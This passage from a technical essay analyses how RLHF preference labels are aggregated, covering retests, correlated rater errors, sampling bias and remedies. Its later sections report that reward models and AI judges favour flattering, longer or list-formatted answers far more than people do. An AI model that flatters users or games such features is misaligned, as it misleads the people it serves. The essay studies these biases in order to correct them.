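The two views can also lead to the same rule. Nathan (2023), in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, reports a theorem by Pivato that a rule maximises total utility, for some way of assigning utilities to ballots, if and only if it is the maximum-likelihood estimate for some pattern of errors. The equivalence holds because taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so a Borda point can represent either a unit of utility or a unit of evidence.

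But the rule needs a different defence in each case:

| | One right answer | Different interests |
|---|---|---|
| What the Borda rule assumes about three responses | The best response is in first place as many times more often than in second as it is in second than in last | The expected gain in utility from last place to second is the same as from second to first |
| How to check this | Give raters questions with known answers | Survey how much people gain from each response |
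| Who should count for more | More accurate raters | People with more at stake |

Evidence for one defence doesn't support the other. A developer might find that raters are good at spotting arithmetic errors and usually rank the best answer first or second. But the developer couldn't tell from this how much a person loses by getting their second choice of tone.

If raters err independently on a question with two possible answers, weighting each rater's vote by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the rater's probability of being right, gives the most probable answer. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one expert outweighs five ordinary raters. A utilitarian couldn't defend these weights on a question of taste, because an expert who likes technical answers doesn't benefit five times as much from them as a beginner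 does from simple ones.

### Asking the same people twice

A single round of votes on B and R can't show which view is right. Suppose first that all raters are alike, and each picks B with a 60% chance, as if by tossing a weighted coin. Now suppose that 60% of raters always pick B and 40% always pick R. The pooled data are the same, however many raters there are, but the two cases come apart when the same people answer again:

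| | Everyone tosses a 60/40 coin | Two fixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for B | 60% | 60% |
| Two different raters agree | 52% | 52% |
| The same rater agrees with their earlier choice | 52% | 100% |

The figure of 52% is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, the chance of getting B twice or R twice.

Most groups of raters probably fall somewhere in between. Let $q_i$ be the chance that person $i$ picks B on any one occasion, and suppose that the two occasions are independent. With an average $q_i$ of 0.6, the expected agreement between a person's first and second answers is

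$$0.52 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_i).$$

Agreement of 76% would mean a variance of 0.12, halfway between the two extremes, but different mixtures could produce that figure. Half the raters could have fixed preferences while the other half choose at random. Or every rater could belong to one of two camps and mistakenly pick the other camp's response 14% of the time. In that case, B's camp would contain 64% of the raters, since random mistakes pull a vote towards 50/50.

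A retest also can't show whether a steady answer is correct. Someone who believes a common myth will repeat it every time, and a whole group may share the mistake. Wavering doesn't always mean that a rater has made an error, either. People may pick one response today and the other tomorrow because it makes little difference to them which one they get.

### What retests and ratings have found

Published retests of preferences between chatbot responses seem to be rare. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small one. First, 87 people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called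 a response "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

If each rater had a settled preference for every pair and recorded the wrong one with probability $e$, the two answers would agree with probability $1 - 2e(1-e)$. Agreement of 68% gives $e = 0.2$, so about one label in five would contradict the rater's settled preference. This estimate is rough because the margin of error on the 68% is more than 10 percentage points either way, and because the study counted a move to "about the same" as a change. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, although one would expect it if people waver most when little is at stake.

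Measuring how much of a disagreement is wavering requires comparing this rate of self-agreement with how often different people agree about the same pairs. The study can't provide the second rate, because everyone judged answers to their own questions. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% between human raters who compared responses to 300 prompts, which is higher than the self-agreement rate. On the same pairs, people should not agree with each other more often than with themselves, so the two tasks must differ too much for a comparison.

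*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a better retest design. Raters saw some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reversed order, so a habit of favouring the response on the left would not make them look consistent. The raters were highly consistent, but they were judging how similar two responses were, which may be easier to repeat than a preference.

Other measures of reliability don't distinguish between the two views. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, randomly split the preference labels in half, and estimated preferences separately from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the ads were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't. With enough raters, the totals would be very stable whether the raters were tossing coins or belonged to fixed groups.

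Broader samples show that people in different places and situations want different things from a chatbot. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries in the PRISM data set, published in 2024, and found that these preferences were subjective and depended on context. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at disagreement within one country. They recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and gave each of 107 prompts to three of them. Participants marked each of a prompt's three responses as acceptable or not, instead of choosing the best one.

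In 79% of the prompts, a majority of the three raters accepted at least two responses. Chua and colleagues conclude that training on a single winner discards responses that are valid from other cultural or practical points of view. The 79% figure is weak evidence for this. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each rating independently had that chance of being an acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. By the same calculation, 18% of prompts would have two or more unanimously accepted responses. The study found 21.5%, a difference well within the range of chance.

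Participants' written reasons are more informative. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three raters accepted practical advice about local culture, and two also accepted an answer that read the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. It is hard to say that any of them made a mistake. However, Chua and colleagues assigned prompts at random without balancing the groups, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement is associated with ethnicity or region.

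The study suggests that votes can also split because people find more than one response acceptable. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response to a prompt. If forced to choose between two acceptable responses, such a person would still add a full vote to one side. A 60/40 split could therefore consist mostly of people who don't much mind which response wins, and a few on one side who do.

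### Detecting missing information in pooled data

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed an early method for detecting such problems, called distributional preference learning. Instead of a single score, their method gives each response a range of possible scores, which in one version is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. The model then predicts that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

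$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters are inconsistent about a response across many comparisons, the fit gives it a larger $\sigma$. The share of the variation that the responses themselves explain is

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \text{mean}[\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

The rest comes from whatever the data leave out, such as who the rater was or what the instructions said.

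The test used two sets of comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The explained share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. So the method detected the two aims in the combined data, although nobody had told the model about them. A second version, which didn't assume normal distributions, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. The drop for the combined data seems robust, but the levels depend on the version, so a developer couldn't take 0.53 on its own as a sign of mixed aims.

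The method can't distinguish error from difference. Coin-tossers and fixed groups produce the same pooled labels, so they also produce the same $r^2$.

Whether disagreement is error or difference matters when deciding what to do about disputed responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution of scores, which penalises responses that divide raters. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. In the version of their model that doesn't assume normal distributions, the share of prompts on which the harmful answer outscored the safe one fell from 32% to 13%. The share was 25% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons didn't change.

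This caution seems sensible for harmful answers. But in the Pell Grant example, it would hide the information, because the bottom of the distribution reflects only the majority's small loss from seeing it.

### Linking labels to raters

Later work has tried to get the missing information from better records. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume several types of user, each with its own utilities, and aim to maximise average utility across the population. A technical reason they give for averaging is that comparisons never reveal the zero point of a person's utility scale, so adding a constant to the utilities of everyone in one type leaves the data unchanged. Suppose response X is worth 4 to one type and 1 to the other, and Y is worth 2 to both. Choosing the response with the higher minimum utility gives Y. If we add 5 to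 all of the second type's utilities, the same rule gives X, whereas the average favours X in both cases.

They also extend the earlier impossibility result for anonymous labels to raters whose inconsistency in choosing depends on how much they care.

A small change to the records helps. Suppose the developer knows which labels came from the same person. Let $J_1$ be the chance that a random rater picks B both times when asked twice, and $J_2$ the chance that they pick B and then R. The overall chance of picking B is $J_1 + J_2$, so

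$$J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(q_i).$$

For the coin-tossers this is $0.36 - 0.6^2 = 0$, and for the two fixed groups it is $0.6 - 0.6^2 = 0.24$. Raters don't have to judge the same pair twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, then use it to predict what would happen if a question were repeated. This avoids the problem of people remembering their earlier choices, but it relies on the model generalising well from similar questions.

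They then convert this variance into an estimate of how much people's utility gaps differ, and use it to correct the training. The correction is an approximation that works when most people's gaps are fairly close to the average, which they aren't in the Pell Grant example. With the true variance of 19.4, the formula predicts that $-16\%$ of choices would favour showing the information, which is impossible. If people choose without errors, linked labels show that there are two groups but not how much each has at stake.

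Richer data allow an exact solution. Suppose one rater of each type judges every pair of responses, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If $d_u$ is the gap in utility between two responses for type $u$, that type's odds of preferring the first response are $e^{d_u}$. When all types agree, the odds that they prefer the first response are the product of these individual odds, $e^{\sum_u d_u}$. Unanimous choices therefore reveal the total utility gap, even though the types want different things. For example, with gaps of $+2$ and $-1$, both types prefer the first response in 24% of cases and both prefer the second in 9%, which gives odds of $e^1$.

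In this example, the method throws away the other 68% of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, which uses all the labels but requires more training.

In a test on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the agreement method produced a reward model that ranked 93.9% of test pairs correctly by average utility, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous labels. This modest gain took more labels, because the simulation kept drawing choices until all three types agreed.

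Someone still has to decide what counts as a type. Shirali and colleagues also analysed a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric car, and estimated utilities separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda winner was an answer that no group liked best, and a different answer had the highest average utility. But the estimates treat each group's answers as random choices by identical people. Disagreement among Republicans about electric cars therefore counts as noise, although they may want different cars.

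### Factual, safety and taste questions

Dai and Fleisig observe that research on RLHF has focused almost entirely on predicting judgements of new responses, which is reasonable only if raters don't meaningfully disagree. Whether they do depends largely on the type of question.

If a question has a factual answer, it makes sense to treat disagreement as error. A developer can give more weight to accurate raters, and a minority that is wrong loses nothing by being outvoted. But on hard questions most raters may be wrong, and the jury theorem is then a reason to ask one expert instead of 100 other people. Some questions only look factual, such as when Malaysia became independent, an example given by Chua and colleagues. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Both dates are defensible, and a good response would probably explain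 this instead of choosing the date with more votes.

Safety questions often combine the two kinds of disagreement. Whether instructions would let someone make a poison is a factual question, and it may take a specialist to notice that they would. Suppose 2% of the responses to some type of prompt are dangerous, and each rater flags 20% of the dangerous responses and 1% of the harmless ones. If the raters err independently and exactly one of five flags a response, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 2% to about 15%. If releasing a dangerous response is ten times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the developer should withhold the response rather than discard the single flag as noise, even though the other four raters saw no problem.

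Deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for a more useful answer means weighing people's interests, and the people who would bear the risk are often not the raters or even the users. Even if most raters would enjoy an unrestricted chatbot, we would know little about the welfare of someone whom another user might harm with it. More accurate votes wouldn't fix this, because the problem is whose interests the votes represent.

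Disagreement about tone, length and style usually reflects different tastes, so treating the smaller group as mistaken misrepresents what people want. Asking the same people again can help show whether the groups are stable. If people choose differently each time, either response is probably good enough. If they choose consistently, the developer can offer each group its preferred style, or estimate how much each group would lose from a single style for everyone.

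## Shared bias and correlated errors among raters

Averaging over many raters works because independent errors with an expected value of zero tend to cancel. Real raters can depart from this in three ways:

- All raters may lean the same way, for instance towards longer answers.
- Raters in one group may share errors that other people don't make, perhaps because they work for the same company or follow the same instructions.
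- A few people may supply most of the labels, so that each person's quirks enter the data hundreds of times.

Recruiting more raters helps if too few people supply the labels. It helps against errors shared within a group only if the new raters belong to other groups, and it does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. Pivato cites ample evidence that people's beliefs about their own happiness are subject to systematic biases and illusions, but his averaging theorem assumes that errors have an expected value of zero.

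### The effective number of raters

Suppose each of $n$ raters makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}{n}.$$

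With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated raters are therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

| Raters | Worth if $\rho = 0$ | Worth if $\rho = 0.01$ | Worth if $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.01, the average of 10,000 raters is about as accurate as the average of 99 independent ones, and no number of raters can do better than $1/\rho = 100$ independent ones. Each error has a part that all raters share and a part that is the rater's own. The shared part accounts for only 1% of the variance, so two raters' errors would look almost unrelated, but averaging removes the individual parts and leaves the shared part unchanged.

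If raters share errors only within their own group, the limit depends on the number of groups. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Each group is equivalent to about 9.6 independent raters, and the five together to about 48. Adding raters to these five groups could never raise the total above 50. If the same 1,000 people came from 100 groups of ten, they would be equivalent to about 526 independent raters.

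The formula also applies when a few people each supply many labels, with each person treated as a group. Suppose 50 people supply 200 labels each on one kind of question, and the errors in any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.3. The 10,000 labels are then equivalent to about 165 independent ones. If each person supplied only three labels, 10,000 labels would be equivalent to 6,250 independent ones.

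All these correlations are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate responses for RLHF. The correlation probably varies between kinds of question, so a single figure for a whole data set wouldn't be very informative.

### What the theorems allow

Pivato concedes that members of a community may have correlated utilities, intensities and errors, and says he assumed independence only to simplify the exposition. His extension to weakly correlated voters requires a limit on the total size of the covariances between voters as the population grows. The variance of an average is the sum of all the covariances divided by $n^2$, so it vanishes if this sum grows more slowly than $n^2$. A constant correlation of 0.01 between every two voters would not meet that condition.

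Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, states such conditions in full for questions that have a right answer. His theorem covers majority voting, plurality, the Borda rule, Kemeny and other Condorcet-consistent rules. The probability that the rule finds the right answer approaches 1 as the population grows if:

- each voter's expected vote points to the right answer, by some margin;
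- the average variance of the votes grows more slowly than the population;
- the average covariance between different voters' errors shrinks to zero.

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a large jury choosing between two answers by majority vote still finds the right one if the average covariance between jurors is small enough. Pivato describes this result as a special case of his own.

Whether the average covariance shrinks depends on how the population grows. If every rater shares errors with at most 20 colleagues, almost all pairs of raters in a large population have unrelated errors, so the average covariance approaches zero. But if five companies employ all the raters in equal numbers, about a fifth of all pairs work for the same company, however many people the companies hire. If colleagues share errors, the average covariance then does not approach zero, and the theorem does not apply.

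It also excludes a bias strong enough to make the expected vote favor the wrong answer. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers 60% of the time on most prompts, but on one prompt in ten a misleading cue lowers this to 40%. A majority of 101 raters is right on about 98% of the ordinary prompts and 2% of the misleading ones, or 88% overall. Larger panels can only approach 90%. If the raters had the same average accuracy of 58% but made independent errors, a majority of 101 would be right about 95% of the time, and larger panels would approach 100%.

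The correlation between raters in this example is only about 0.015. Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the misleading prompts either, because two raters agree 52% of the time on each kind of prompt.

When errors are positively correlated, adding members to a small panel can make it less accurate. Kaniovski (2008) proved this for a model in which all jurors are alike, and showed that once the jury reaches a certain size, further jurors help.

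### Bias in the 60/40 example

Suppose B is longer than the other two responses, and a share $q$ of all raters rank B, R, G because of this, whatever they really want. The raters in B's camp already have this ranking, so only raters in the other camp change theirs. The share who rank B, R, G rises from 60% to $60\% + 40\%\times q$. Under the Borda rule, B and R tie when this share is two thirds, at $q = 1/6$, and B wins when $q$ is larger.

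If one rater in five has the bias, B gets 136 points per 100 raters and R gets 132, even though the bias changes only 8 of the 100 rankings. If R is the better response, adding raters makes B's mistaken win more likely. B wins a little over 60% of the time with a random sample of 100 raters, and 99.8% of the time with a sample of 10,000.

A Condorcet-consistent rule elects B with or without this bias. It has the opposite weakness, since a bias towards R can change its winner but not Borda's:

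| What the bias makes a rater do | Borda winner | Result of majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank B, R, G | R, then B once more than 1/6 of raters have the bias | B throughout |
| Rank R, G, B | R throughout | B, then R once more than 1/6 have the bias |
| Put G first and keep the other two in order | R, then G above about 38% | B up to 1/6, then a cycle, then G above 1/2 |

Neither approach is more resistant to bias in general. In the last row, a fairly small bias creates a majority cycle, and the winner then depends on how the rule deals with cycles. Minimax would elect B until a third of raters had the bias, then R until 40% had it, and then G. Borda keeps R for almost as long. With a strong enough bias, both elect G, although without the bias everybody would prefer R to G.

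The Borda rule averages over many comparisons, so it dilutes a bias that affects only a single pair of responses. But a bias towards length raises a long response's average, because the response is long in every comparison.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how bias and correlation differ. Suppose raters give a fifth of the labels under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting response. The comforting response's share in the pooled data rises by $0.2 \times 15 = 3$ points. If the 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.2 within groups reduces their effective number to 25, but the shift is still 3 points.

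Correlation makes such a bias harder to detect. Near an even split, the standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 independent raters, but 10 points if correlation reduces their effective number to 25. A 3-point shift would then be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Even without correlation, a million labels with a 3-point bias have about the same typical error as 278 independent, unbiased labels.

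Training can then enlarge the shift. Raising a response's share from 50% to 53% gives it a lead of 0.12 in the reward model's score. If the developer trains the language model with the same weak penalty as in the earlier example ($\beta = 10$), two responses that started out equally likely end up with probabilities of about 77% and 23%.

It is not known whether strain has such effects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no data of their own. Their evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation, where people see violent and abusive material, often with little support. They predict that the more of this material raters see, the more they will prefer unconditionally validating responses. Testing this requires records that only the companies have. The hypothesis would be weakened if labels stayed stable over time, after allowing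 for changes in topics, models and instructions.

### Measured biases

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how five features of a response affect people's and models' preferences: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then undo the exaggeration in a second rewrite. Both versions had therefore been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs.

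The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models' choices conflicted with it in more than 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for lists, because people liked the lists too.

Some of this conflict is probably noise in the human judgements. If people split 60/40 on every pair, the majority of a three-person panel would favor the more popular response only 65% of the time. A model that always chose the more popular response would then disagree with the panel on 35% of pairs. The gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version is less sensitive to such noise and averaged 20.5 percentage points.

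Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one response contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If lists alone caused the 65.5% preference, a list would add 0.64 to a response's Bradley–Terry score, more than the 0.41 by which B leads R when 60% of raters prefer B. But responses with lists may also have been better in other ways, and a list can make a response more useful, so one can't treat the whole effect as error.

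More worryingly, the features in the controlled pairs correlated slightly negatively with human preferences, averaging −0.12, but positively with a reward model's preferences, at 0.36. This suggests that a reward model can pick up a weak association in its training data and rely on it much more than people do. Unbiased raters would not fully prevent this, because useful answers may happen to be longer or contain more technical terms.

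Evidence on whether raters favour answers that agree with the user is mixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the more flattering version only about half the time, while the AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Both results can be true, since an answer can share the user's opinion without praising the user. People may also favour agreement with their own views more than agreement with a stranger's.

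The order in which responses appear can also affect judgements. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the influences that consistently sway AI judges, along with length and a preference for a judge's own writing. Suppose that, in the 60/40 example, a fifth of judgements go to whichever response comes first. B then gets 68% of the votes against R if it always comes first and 48% if it always comes second, so the order decides the majority. Randomising the order gives B 58% and turns the bias into ordinary noise, which doesn't favour either response.

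### AI judges in place of people

AI judges make it cheap to collect many judgements of the same pair. But the judges may share training data, a model family, prompts or criteria, and so make the same mistakes, as Yang and colleagues point out. They cite studies that found substantial correlations between the errors of AI judges. A hundred copies of one model mostly give the same judgement, and even models from different companies can have the same bias, as the results for flattery suggest.

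Pivato describes a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List about human voters. If all voters draw on the same few unreliable sources, even a very large population can't be more reliable than those sources. The theorem seems to fit AI judges well, and their common source could be the text they learned from or a written list of principles.

Repeated approval can create false confidence when reviewers share a bias. Suppose 80% of the labels in a data set are correct, and AI reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones. Half of the wrong labels favour a response because of a misleading feature, such as extra length, and reviewers approve 90% of these too. They approve only 30% of the other wrong labels. One approval raises the chance that a label is correct from 80% to 86%. After ten approvals the chance is 89%, and further approvals can't raise it, because reviewers approve the misleading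 labels as often as the correct ones. Someone who treated the ten approvals as independent evidence would put the chance at 99.6%.

Yang and colleagues prove more generally that treating judgements as independent can make a system arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their method, JABER, tracks two possible explanations for agreement: the label is right, or it is wrong and the reviewers share a bias. At each step it can accept the label, ask for another review, obtain a new label, send the case to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. It chooses by weighing the cost of each action against the expected loss from errors.

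In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, JABER reduced the expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead reduced it by an average of 10.05% compared with planning one step ahead. On the fact-checking data set FEVER, JABER made no labelling errors, and its costs were 2.67% and 16.99% lower than those of the two alternatives. These gains are mostly modest, and the proof that JABER's choices are optimal assumes knowledge of how often each bias occurs and how it affects reviewers. Fact-checking also has right answers, whereas an arbitrator in a dispute about tone would only add another preference.

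### Raters who differ from the people affected

A pool of raters can mislead even if every rater reports their own preferences perfectly. Suppose the people who will use a chatbot split 60/40 as before, but B's supporters are more likely than R's to become raters. The Borda rule switches from R to B once B's supporters are more than a third more likely to do so. If R's supporters are the more likely raters instead, the majority switches from B to R once they are more than one and a half times as likely as B's supporters to become raters.

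This has the same effect as giving B's supporters more weight, but people can be overrepresented for reasons unrelated to how much they have at stake, such as having free time or speaking English.

Sebastin Santy and colleagues, whom Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, found that data sets and models for language tasks align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Careful recruitment can also narrow the pool of raters. For four of their five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had approval rates of at least 99% on the recruitment site and had passed its test for AI tasks. This probably kept out many careless raters, but people who often do such tasks may react to lists or jargon differently from ordinary users.

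If developers know which groups are overrepresented, they can weight the raters to correct for it. Suppose B's camp makes up 75% of the raters but 60% of the users. Weights of 0.8 for B's camp and 1.6 for R's match the split among users, but reduce the effective number of raters by about 11%. In practice, developers don't know the true split of preferences, so they would have to weight by characteristics such as age, income or country. This works only if the raters in each group want the same things, on average, as the rest of the group.

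Weighting also can't represent people who are missing from the rater pool. If no rater needs a Pell Grant, no set of weights will reveal how much the information matters to students who do. More labels from the same pool would only give a more precise estimate of what better-off people want.

### Remedies and their limits

Limiting the number of labels per person is a simple way to prevent a few raters from dominating the data, but it does not reduce a bias that all raters share. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed each participant at most three judgements in each of those four studies. Developers who do this have to recruit and train many more people, who may make more mistakes because they have less practice. They also get fewer labels from each person, which makes it harder to tell a rater's mistakes from real differences of opinion.

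More varied raters can reduce shared errors, especially if different groups err in opposite directions. If one group leans 5 points towards long answers and an equally large group leans 5 points towards short ones, the biases cancel. Pivato recommends encouraging such negative correlations through diversity in how people think and what information they see, and says that "there is no such thing as 'too much' anticorrelation". But if both groups lean towards long answers, one by 5 points and the other by 3, the combined data still lean 4 points that way. Varied raters are also more likely to want different things, so their disagreements may not be errors and should not always be cancelled out.

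Developers can also balance the pairs, for instance by comparing responses of similar length. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar after the pairs were labeled. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing response, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original winner. This teaches a reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it has that feature.

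The training cut the average gap between how often people and reward models chose the exaggerated version from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Conflict with the human majority fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did before the training. So developers should first measure whether a reward model overvalues a feature, though some biases may come from features that nobody has thought to test.

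Statistical models can estimate shared factors without a list of features specified in advance. Yang and colleagues describe one called CARE, which separates the quality of a response from other factors that influence many AI judges, and another that estimates how strongly each pair of judges depends on each other. But good answers and misleading features both make judges agree. If all judges favour answers that are long and accurate, their scores alone aren't enough to tell whether they are responding to length or accuracy. Distinguishing the two requires further assumptions or some answers of known quality.

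Expert checks can supply these. In the example with AI reviewers, suppose an expert judges 90% of labels correctly and makes errors independently of the AI reviewers. If a label has passed ten AI reviews, the expert's approval raises the chance that it is correct from 89% to 98.6%. Ten more AI reviews would add almost nothing. About 40 randomly chosen checks can measure a share to within 15 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is enough to detect a large bias. Measuring it to within 3 points takes about 1,070 checks.

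Expert checks should include cases where the raters agree, because a strong shared bias produces agreement. Checking only disputed labels would miss the most misleading cases. Experts can be biased too. They may not notice, for instance, that an answer contains too much jargon for the person who asked. On questions of taste, developers would do better to ask a representative sample of users whether the answer was useful to them.
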